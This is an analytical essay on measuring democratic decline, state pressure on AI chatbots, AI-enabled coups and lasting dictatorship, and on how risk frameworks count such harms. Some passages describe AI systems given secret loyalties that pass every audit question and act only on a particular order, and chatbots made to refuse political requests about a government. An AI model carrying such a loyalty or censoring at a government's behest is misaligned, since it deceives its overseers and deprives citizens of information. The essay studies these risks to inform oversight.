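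Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks 180 countries and territories on press freedom by combining a count of abuses against journalists with a questionnaire for specialists. RSF (2026) reports the lowest average score in the index's 25 years. According to GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists, the legal indicator fell most of the five (political, economic, legal, sociocultural and safety), declining in more than 60% of countries. World Media Group's *2026 RSF World Press Freedom Index* (2026) reports that 52.2% of countries are now in the two worst categories, compared with 13.7% in 2002. Some of that rise may come from RSF's 2022 change in method.

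The United States shows how far the indices can diverge. Nord and colleagues put freedom of expression and the media there at its lowest level in 60 years, and RSF ranks the country 64th. It scored 73 out of 100 on *Freedom on the Net*, the same as in the previous edition, when it lost three points. The three indices cover different subjects and periods, so they can all be right. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears, because their experts read much of the same news.

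### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Little and Meng suspect that experts' standards for judging democracy have changed more than democracy itself has. They looked for a global decline using measures that require little judgment and found hardly any. Up to 2020, ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had in the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The number of jailed journalists had been rising since about 2000, but the number murdered had been falling since about 2008.

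As news coverage of democratic decline increased, Little and Meng argue, experts everywhere may have become stricter. In that case

change in average score = real change in democracy + change caused by experts' strictness,

and the scores alone cannot separate the two. V-Dem's model does not solve the problem, because it assumes that an expert's strictness stays constant over time. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that only experts can detect. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaders who had become better at tilting elections ought to be winning more of them.

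Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that Little and Meng did not measure democracy as most scholars understand it. Leaders who weaken democracy today mostly attack courts, the press and civil society, and rarely stuff ballot boxes. Where V-Dem's electoral index is 0.4 or higher, its correlation with Little and Meng's index is only 0.16. Supposedly objective data also require judgment, such as whether a winner belongs to the ruling party.

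Knutsen and colleagues also doubt that general pessimism would affect answers to narrow questions with defined options. They concede that the model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter in the same years. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected earlier years, going back to 1900, so that they don't judge recent events in isolation. The team tested for pessimism and found no evidence of it. One test checked whether experts consistently lowered their scores between editions. This would detect experts who had come to view the same past year more negatively, but could miss those who judge only new events too harshly.

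*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by a third group of researchers, used observable facts to predict the indices' scores. It found a decline that began later and was milder than some indices suggest, with the average level of democracy falling modestly at most. Freedom House's scores matched the observable facts worst.

Little and Meng's evidence is good for judging whether incumbents had become harder to remove by 2020, but poor for judging whether the press was still free. In Hungary, election results alone would show a series of government victories followed by a healthy change of power in 2026, but not what had happened to the country's newspapers. V-Dem's experts can detect such changes, though nobody can completely rule out that the experts' standards have shifted together.

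The dispute matters more for judging the world than for judging a single country. The two critics, Little and Meng, write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that all sides agree democracy is declining in at least some countries. If experts have become stricter by the same amount everywhere, the effect largely cancels out when comparing two countries in the same year. It doesn't if experts judge a notorious country more harshly than an obscure one.

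Global averages also depend on how one weights countries. Nord and colleagues find that democracy is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, but to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. Neither side in the dispute has evidence about AI, because their data end in 2022 at the latest, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year.

### Isolating the effect of AI

Nord and colleagues attribute Britain's recent decline largely to freedom of expression and the media. Their data can't show whether chatbots contributed, because no V-Dem score covers AI systems alone. Researchers could partly fill this gap by comparing a chatbot's answers in two neighboring countries that share a language. For example, they could ask the same chatbot identical questions in Romanian every week in Romania and Moldova. If the answers changed only in Moldova, just after its government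 had pressured the provider, that pressure would be the most likely cause. The comparison would miss any influence through training text, which reaches Romanian speakers in both countries, and any change the company made for everyone who uses the language. Like any audit, it would also lack a neutral baseline.

Yearly indices are slow to register change. V-Dem now dates the start of Cambodia's democratic decline to 2015, but it added the country to its list of autocratizing countries only in the 2026 report, because small yearly losses took a decade to add up. State influence on AI could add years to this delay if it comes through training data.

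A public log of government requests to AI companies would give earlier warning, because a request comes before any resulting change in the AI's answers. Such a log is event data, a record of individual incidents. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data for tracking erosion on the ground, but warns that it is hard to compare across countries. A log would also record attempts rather than effects, and an empty one could mean that the government was restrained or that companies complied without a formal request.

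A government that controls chatbots usually controls newspapers and television as well, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage to attribute to AI. Companies often launch products in some places before others, and researchers can use the gap. Google's AI summaries, for instance, reached Americans in May 2024 and Germans in March 2025. Suppose a government is closing newspapers throughout a country, and a chatbot that follows its line launches in the north a year before the south. In the north, the share of people who know about a minister's corruption trial falls from 60% to 50%. In the south it falls from 60% to 54%. The estimated effect of the chatbot is

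(50 − 60) − (54 − 60) = −4 percentage points,

and the other six points come from whatever affected both regions, including the newspaper closures.

This calculation assumes that knowledge in the two regions would have changed equally without the chatbot. That may be false, since companies tend to launch first where people are richer, younger or better connected. People in the south may also use the chatbot before it launches there or hear about its answers from friends. Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of having a censored chatbot rather than none. Measuring the effect of the censorship itself would require comparing a censored chatbot with an uncensored one.

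### When control hides its own effects

Repression that scares critics into silence can reduce the number of people punished. Suppose 1,000 people publish criticism of a government and it punishes 100 of them. The government then starts punishing half of its critics, and only 100 people still dare to publish. The number punished falls to 50, although repression has become much worse. Similarly, a fall in the number of jailed journalists may mean that a country has become freer or that its journalists have stopped criticizing the government.

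People also hide their opinions from pollsters. A list experiment lets them answer without exposing themselves. Researchers show half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments in China and published the results in 2024. Over 90% of participants expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments implied that only 50% to 70% supported it.

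The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation. With 2,000 participants, a direct question has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A list experiment of the same size has a margin of about 9 points if the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, and matching the direct question would take 16 times as many people. A more serious weakness for studying AI is that list experiments can uncover opinions people hide, but someone who never learned about the minister's trial has not formed an opinion on it. Surveys therefore also need to test what people know.

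State control of chatbots and AI summaries could also affect the experts who score it. Most of V-Dem's experts are citizens or residents of the countries they rate, and they may use these tools themselves. If the tools left out arrests or closures, some experts might score the government too highly, the opposite of the error Little and Meng suspect. Experts' training should protect them to some extent, and nobody has yet shown that this bias occurs.

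### Indicators to track

The first threshold in the table is V-Dem's own, and the rest are matters of judgment. Little and Meng suggest measuring the share of media that the state owns, which experts could record with little room for bias. In Hungary, that measure would have missed hundreds of outlets owned by a nominally private foundation. The table therefore also counts outlets whose owners are close to the government, although deciding who is close requires judgment.

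| Indicator | Source | Change that should raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Media censorship and self-censorship | V-Dem, yearly | Either score falls by 0.5 points or more, and the intervals do not overlap |
| News media that the state or its allies own | Company registers and audience data | Their share of the audience passes half |
| Gap between a model's refusal rates for requests about this government and about others | A fixed set of requests, weekly | The gap widens by 10 percentage points and stays wider for a month |
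| Government requests to AI companies | Company logs | Any request about an election, a leader or a protest, or a company that stops publishing its log |
| Voters who get political information from AI | Surveys | The share doubles between elections, or 10% call AI their main source of news |
| AI providers that depend on the government | Ownership, contracts, licences and bans | They serve more than half of users, or the government blocks a major rival |
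| Hidden opposition | Direct questions and list experiments | The gap between the two results grows by more than the margin of error, about 13 points with 2,000 people for each method |

The weekly test needs a large sample because it measures the change in the gap between two refusal rates. If the refusal rate for questions about the government rises from 14% to 24% and the rate for questions about other governments stays at 14%, an auditor needs about 430 independent answers per group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the last weeks of a campaign, the auditor should run the test every day and add questions about polling places, the vote count and any emergency decree, because the election could be over after a month's wait.

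Several of these changes can have innocent causes. A new model may refuse more requests of every kind, and more voters may use chatbots because chatbots have improved. The most worrying combination is a wider refusal gap in a country where many voters already rely on AI and the censorship score is falling, because the government has both a record of silencing critics and a new way to reach voters.

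## Whether AI could make information control last

Hungary's government controlled most of the country's news for years and then lost an election. If governments that control AI-mediated information also lose power in the end, the harm is serious but recoverable. But even a small chance that AI could keep such a government in office indefinitely would matter a great deal.

Researchers call the second possibility lock-in but disagree about its definition. *What is lock-in* lists several definitions. Under a loose one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's stricter version requires a single authority at the top of the world order, run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can), with values that never change. A dictatorship that lasts 80 years instead of 40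 falls far short of Riedel's definition, though some people would live their whole lives under it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because humanity would lose its future either way. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can escape, those that a small group enforces, and those that most people mistakenly want. Information control could contribute to all three, but only the third depends mainly on what people believe.

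### How dictatorships have ended

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether it was luck that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake their citizens through an official ideology, terror and control of the media, the army and the economy.

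He thinks luck had a lot to do with it. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened because of the leaders who came after them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers and traders work for themselves, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms and then lost control of them.

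Caplan argues that these changes happened partly because senior officials saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind in technology and may become too weak to defend itself. He concludes that totalitarian rule would be most stable if there were no free countries.

Ordinary dictators are usually in more danger from regime insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied about 300 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. These figures count leaders, and the regime often survived under the general who took over.

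Eliminating just one of these dangers isn't enough to make a regime last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 2% chance each year of falling to a split among insiders, and a 1% chance each of falling to a bad succession, a mass protest or a foreign power. The total is about 5% a year, so such regimes last 20 years on average. If perfect information control prevented every protest, the total would fall to 4% and the average would rise to 25 years. For the average to reach 1,000 years, the total would have to fall to 0.1%, which would require nearly eliminating all four dangers.

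Insiders often desert a ruler when they see crowds in the street, so a government that prevents protests may also prevent some splits among insiders.

### Caplan's 5%

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 years. He admits that this involves guesswork, and he didn't calculate it from a model or a count of past cases. But he argues that a number makes a belief easier to dispute and revise.

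His estimate depends more on the number of independent countries than on cheap genetic screening for personality. It drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall over those 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if only one remains. With cheap screening, his estimate is 3% if parents are free to decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

These figures limit how likely he can think world government is. If *x* is the chance that only one country remains, and every other future carries a risk of just 0.1%, then

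5% = *x* × 25% + (1 − *x*) × 0.1%,

which gives *x* ≈ 20%. If futures with a few large states carry a higher risk, *x* must be lower. Caplan therefore puts the chance of a single world state at no more than about one in five. Anyone who considers that far too high should also reject his 5%.

Caplan's estimate also barely addresses AI. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in a field such as AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent that country from keeping a monopoly long enough to do so. An assessor who expects one country or company to pull far ahead should therefore use a higher figure than Caplan's.

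The estimate excludes dictatorships that rule only one country. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable, because many provide a tolerable life and have less to fear from comparisons with other countries. This describes present-day China better than his account of Mao's rule does, and lasting control seems more likely to come from a milder regime of this kind than from a world state.

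In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours judges lasting totalitarianism not particularly likely, because a regime would face technical obstacles and resistance. It considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely.

### What more advanced AI could add

At present even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let a crowd of about 70,000 march, and the government fell within weeks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

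They identify three dangers. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three ways to take power with such systems: subverting an existing army, building a private armed force, or winning office and then dismantling the checks on it. The last resembles what Fidesz did in Hungary, except that Fidesz needed people to run its television stations and count the votes.

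Secret loyalties connect this scenario with control over chatbots' answers. A government that can secretly make a company change a model's political answers in post-training might use the same access to give the model a secret loyalty. Auditors would have more trouble finding the loyalty than the changed answers, because the model could answer every test question fairly and reveal its loyalty only when given a particular order.

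Keeping power for centuries is harder than seizing it, but *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make this feasible. AGI could preserve a detailed statement of a ruler's values without error and run institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years.

The first half rests on ordinary engineering. Suppose each stored copy of an instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year. If a machine keeps three copies and corrects any that differs from the other two, the instruction is lost only if at least two fail in the same year, which has about a 3 in a million chance of happening. With seven copies, at least four would have to fail, and the chance falls to about 1 in 30 billion. A human regime can copy its constitution just as exactly, but each generation of officials may read it differently.

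The second half is more doubtful because it requires AI that reliably does what the ruler intended, even in situations he never imagined, and no one yet knows how to guarantee that. It also requires that no rival be strong enough to interfere. The claim covers only what would be technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important in history, but he concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

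### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI already strengthens an autocracy. The paper studies facial recognition, which police can use to identify people in a crowd. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

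Police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. Departments that acquired the AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired were desk staff.

Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy facial-recognition AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather, which officials can't control and which can make protest more likely, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favored protest raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where they had also bought more cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

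The study also describes a cycle that could make control last longer. After winning their first police contract in a restive area, companies produced about 49% more software over two years, including products for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus paid for better technology, some of which the police could buy later.

The main estimate is fairly imprecise, and the count of unrest comes largely from news reports, which censors can suppress. The researchers found similar effects for protests, public demands and threats, which officials probably censor to different degrees. This suggests that censorship doesn't explain the result, though it can't rule that out. The researchers also warn against concluding that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

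The data end before the largest recent test, which came in 2022, when anger at China's zero-Covid policy grew into protests in many cities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that this happened despite extensive censorship and surveillance, and that the Communist Party's control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. AI may make protests less frequent without preventing the rare one that spreads.

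The main drawback of this evidence for assessing the threat from controlled chatbots is that it concerns surveillance, which can deter people without changing what they know. A citizen who stays at home because a camera might recognise her may still know exactly what the government has done.

### The dictator's information problem

Rulers want to stop citizens from voicing discontent, but they also need to know how discontented people are. In East Germany and Tunisia, rulers who had silenced critics were surprised by how quickly their regimes collapsed. Some regimes try to learn about discontent while still suppressing public criticism, by running confidential opinion polls or accepting petitions.

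The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could solve this problem by letting a central government process everything it knows about its people. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied that AI was more likely to make it worse. Officials falsify figures when their careers depend on them, as Wallace had described in *Juking the Stats*, and a model trained on those figures learns their errors. This happens in democracies too, but critics there can point out the errors in public. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) called the 2022 essay's arguments "plausibility claims".

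Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested whether censorship and repression make censorship models less accurate. Citizens who fear punishment don't write what they think, so a model has few examples of real dissent to learn from. Yang obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. He reports in his abstract, reproduced in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. It fell further during crises, when people began to write things the model had rarely seen. Adding more censored posts hardly improved accuracy.

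Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter did help, because they included the kind of criticism that was missing at home. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that such data is only partly usable, since people inside China use coded expressions that rarely appear on foreign platforms. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe data flowing in both directions, with censored text from autocracies also shaping AI built in democracies. According to a summary of their essay on the Journal of Democracy's page about Roberts, autocracies have the overall advantage.

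This complicates Caplan's argument that a totalitarian regime would be safest if no free country existed, because that regime's censors would then have no free speech to learn from. This obstacle may be smaller today than when Yang ran his test, since large language models have already been trained on an enormous amount of uncensored political argument, and a regime could adapt one to recognise dissent. The regime could also read people's private questions to chatbots, which may be franker than their public posts. Once people suspected this, though, they would presumably censor themselves there too.

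Even accurate systems leave rulers to choose between punishing harmless people and missing opponents, a choice that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) calls a calibration dilemma. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising against the government, and a system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags about 900 organisers and 100,000 harmless people, and punishing them all would create many new enemies. A stricter threshold that flags half the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else would cut the false alarms to about 10,000 but miss 500 organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* finds that China has alternated between tightening control and abruptly loosening it.

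None of this shows that badly informed regimes fall quickly. A reader who commented on Farrell's article pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with informants and local officials as its sources. Caplan's history offers similar evidence, since Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade and still died in office. Poor information makes dictators more likely to blunder into wars and famines, which usually hurt citizens first, so it is a better reason to expect disasters under such regimes than to expect the regimes to fall soon.

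### Foreign models and rivals at home

A government that controls every domestic chatbot still has to keep out foreign ones. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, reports the optimistic view that tools such as Claude and ChatGPT may undermine dictatorship because they are difficult to censor. A state can block a foreign company's website, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to stop. A copy on a laptop works without an internet connection and contains much of what people in the country where it was made have written about the regime.

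Smuggled books have seldom brought down governments, and when Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing uncensored internet access, most didn't look for sensitive news. A regime could also require approved software on every phone and computer, which would be expensive but possible. Downloaded models go out of date too. A copy downloaded two years ago can still explain what happened in 1989, but it has no information about last week's arrests.

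Rivals inside the regime may be a bigger problem for the ruler. The people who write the system prompts, choose the raters and hold the passwords could turn the system against him. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, and dictators should too. A ruler who replaces his guards with machines has to trust the engineers, and he probably can't check their work himself. He could divide the systems among competing agencies, as dictators have often done with their security services, but the agencies might then fight each other.

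### How much of the argument needs information control

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists ways AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. AI could deceive and distract people, but it could also isolate citizens from one another, concentrate wealth, improve surveillance and automate violence. The table applies this distinction between deceiving or distracting people and the other methods to the ways regimes have ended.

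| How regimes end | What control of AI answers could do | What other uses of AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Split among insiders | Hide from each insider how many others are unhappy | Detect plots, and replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders |
| Succession | Shape what future leaders grow up believing | Screen candidates for loyalty, or preserve a ruler's instructions after his death |
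| Mass protest | Withhold news of unrest and refuse to help organisers | Identify protesters and automate policing |
| Outside example or defeat | Hide how people live elsewhere | Give the regime a military advantage over free countries |

Information control could plausibly add years or decades to a regime that still depends on people. It works better alongside force than alone. *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (Pop-Eleches and Way, 2023) uses a panel survey in Moldova to argue that censorship determines whether repression provokes a backlash. A chatbot that gives vague answers both makes information tedious to find and buries it under official material. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) explains that these methods are less likely than threats to anger people, because people needn't notice them.

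Information control matters much less for lock-in over centuries. A ruler with a reliably loyal automated army and economy could stay in power even if every citizen knew the truth about him. But if his army were an ordinary one, he would still face generals who know how things really are, even with perfect control over every chatbot. Caplan similarly thought that surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the real danger to such regimes comes from hidden sceptics at the top.

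Control of information could matter most while a leader is still replacing people with machines. He still needs those people not to object, and a population that doesn't understand what is happening is less likely to stop him. An assessor should therefore attribute to information control only the risk it adds. To use invented numbers, if the chance of lasting AI-enabled dictatorship this century were 1% without information control and 1.2% with it, information control would account for 0.2 percentage points and other uses of AI for the rest.

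### What would change the estimate

The clearest reason to raise the probability would be armed forces or police that no longer need human consent to act against citizens. Exclusive government access to the most capable models would be another, especially if no court or parliament could inspect how officials used them. An audit that found a secret loyalty in a widely used model would be a third. Caplan's estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries, so a long decline in the number of free countries should also raise it, even if no world government is in sight.

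A succession would be particularly informative. If a regime that relies heavily on AI passed power to a new leader twice in a row without a split or a change of course, it would have done what earlier totalitarian regimes failed to do. One smooth handover would prove little, because many ordinary dictatorships have managed that.

The probability should fall if large protests keep breaking out in places where police have had facial recognition for years. Repeating the *AI-tocracy* study with data from after 2020 would show whether the effect it found lasted or protesters adapted. Researchers could also repeat Yang's test with a current language model. If accuracy still collapsed in a crisis, the data problem would be a lasting weakness of automated censorship. If it didn't, one of the better arguments against durable control would be much weaker.

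Open-weight models are worth watching for the same reason. In ten years' time, a government will find it hard to become the only source of answers if people can still run capable models on ordinary computers, but much easier if the best models run only in a few guarded data centres and governments license the chips.

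## Risk frameworks and what each one counts

A minister or funder comparing state control of AI answers with pandemics or cyberattacks needs a risk framework, which is a set of rules for deciding which harms count and how to measure them. Governments, companies and researchers have published many frameworks, and a threat ranked near the top in one can be missing from another.

An invented case makes the differences between the frameworks easier to see. Over six years, the government of a democracy puts lawful pressure on AI companies. It writes neutrality terms into its contracts, a regulator fines one company for a vaguely defined electoral harm, and a friend of the governing party buys another. No official names a forbidden subject. But each new model refuses a few more requests about the government, and by the end the main chatbots won't discuss corruption cases against ministers or draft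 a leaflet about them. Nobody has died, and no company has lost much money.

### The British risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified security assessment. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then place that scenario in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5.

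The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that likelihood covers two years for malicious risks, which change quickly, and five years for others. A risk with a 2% chance of happening each year would therefore fall in the third likelihood band over two years (4.0%) but the fourth over five years (9.6%). It is unclear which period would apply to a government that narrows chatbots' answers by lawful means.

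The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" score of 3 in the 2026 edition can mean up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reported that "catastrophic" risks in an earlier edition involved more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The invented case would score nothing for deaths and very little for cost. It might score something for behaviour or security, but self-government isn't one of the seven dimensions, so officials would have to count its loss under one that is.

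The 2026 edition does include a new risk of interference in the democratic process. Defence Online (2026) links it to measures the government had announced a week earlier, including tougher checks on company donations and a cap on donations from overseas. The entry, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material and "deterioration of the online information space", as well as any foreign involvement in these. Chatbots that avoid discussing ministers could count as this kind of deterioration. But the other examples are things hostile outsiders do to an election, so lawful pressure from ministers themselves does not fit the entry easily.

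### Slow risks

The invented case doesn't belong in the register, mainly because the register covers emergencies. The UK Government assesses slow risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, disinformation and the effects of AI. Officials reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They didn't score the risks for likelihood and impact, because they judged that method less effective for systemic, lasting harms.

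This method suits a gradual change better, but it doesn't produce a number that a minister could compare with the score for a pandemic. Under earlier official guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials were to describe a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase over a set period, which they could then score. The equivalent here might be "the share of lawful political requests that leading chatbots refuse doubles within two years". But that score would cover only two years of a six-year decline, and the damage from any two years might look tolerable.

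None of the 26 risks is misconduct by the British government. The analysis defines "state threats" as actions by foreign governments. It warns that large technology companies may influence governments, but doesn't discuss governments influencing those companies. It also lists end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, as a risk. Encryption does make it harder for police to find criminals, but it also protects journalists from hostile governments.

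Government action appears mostly under "mitigations". For disinformation, these include the Online Safety Act, which makes companies remove illegal false content. One listed benefit is that "policies are easier to implement without dis/misinformation around them". The government in the invented case could claim the same benefit for its own rules, and officials might then record its pressure on AI companies as a mitigation.

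This can happen without a cover-up. The register exists so that public services can prepare for emergencies, and a government can't sensibly draw up an emergency plan against itself. Panels that include academics and charities challenge the assessments, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how they help resolve inconsistent scores. But the panels review risks that officials have submitted, and few officials would submit one that names their own minister.

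Bodies outside government can score its conduct instead. V-Dem does this for almost every country. In the United States, the Leadership Now Project's *Rule of Law & National Security* tracker scores the federal government on conduct such as using troops at home for political purposes and politicising the intelligence agencies. That category scored 7 out of 10, which is high on the tracker's scale. The score depends on an advocacy group's judgement, so it is weaker evidence than V-Dem's scores, but the group doesn't need government approval to publish it.

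The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which Bergamini recommends that governments adopt, counts harm to democracy directly. Assessors consider how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Her report also lists governments among those who might use AI to censor political opinions. Under HUDERIA, the invented case would clearly count as a harm. But the method is voluntary. Assessors also examine one AI system at a time, so they could find each chatbot acceptable and miss the combined effect of the pressure on all of them.

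### What a survey of experts measures

The World Economic Forum asks more than 1,000 experts each year how severe they expect various global risks to be over two years and over ten. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

"Censorship and surveillance" is a separate item, and so is the erosion of human rights and civic freedoms. The invented case could fall under any of the four items, so a respondent who worries about it has no single place to record that, and the results don't show its overall severity. Because censorship and surveillance share an item, the results also don't show which of them worries people.

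Separating censorship from misinformation is still useful because the remedy for one can worsen the other. A government might cite the high ranking of misinformation to justify strict rules for chatbots, which might then make them refuse political questions. An assessor should never treat the survey's misinformation ranking as a measure of concern about state control.

The rankings record how severe experts expect each risk to be, not the probability of any event, and those expectations follow the news. The Forum defines a global risk by its effect on a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. Political freedom matters under this definition mainly through its effects on other things, although respondents may well ignore the definition.

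### AI companies' thresholds

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set danger levels for their models. Each company promises to add safeguards or delay release if a model reaches one of these levels.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk. The company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It said it would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning in its rules for users and by investigating influence operations.

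The 2025 version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invented case is plausible, and auditors could measure the refusals. It fails on severity because unwritten leaflets don't cause deaths, however many there are. It probably fails the last test too, because it takes six years and a later government could reverse it.

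Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. This would cover a very persuasive chatbot that a government used to win an election, but not a chatbot that refuses to answer.

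Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, focuses on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. The company's rules about political power are in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, suppress dissidents and journalists or seize power illegitimately. These rules address state control of information more directly than any of the frameworks' thresholds. But they govern what Claude does for the people who give it instructions, and a government with leverage over Anthropic could press it to change the constitution or Claude's training.

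Two features of these frameworks exclude the invented case, whatever threshold the company chooses. First, the frameworks measure what a model can do. A chatbot that refuses more requests has gained no new ability, so a test for dangerous abilities would find nothing wrong and might even rate it as safer.

The frameworks also mostly cover dangers from someone who uses or steals the model, or from the model itself. They can list a hostile state as an attacker, but they leave out the company's own regulator and largest customer, either of which can have the model changed for everyone. Companies have a commercial reason to omit them. After the Trump administration's retaliation against Anthropic, few executives would want to publish a document that lists the White House as a threat.

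### The European code and the international report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that breach the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

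That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The definition doesn't require the manipulator to be a customer, so a government could qualify. Signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and the Code's examples include risks to freedom of expression and democratic processes.

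A company could therefore report the invented case as a systemic risk, which it could hardly do under OpenAI's criteria. It is doubtful that the company would have to, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a lawyer could argue that refusals don't come from a capability. The company would also be reporting to the European Commission. That works well if the pressure comes from Washington or Budapest, but badly if it comes from the Commission. The Digital Services Act suits search products such as ChatGPT's better, because its duties don't depend on a model's capabilities.

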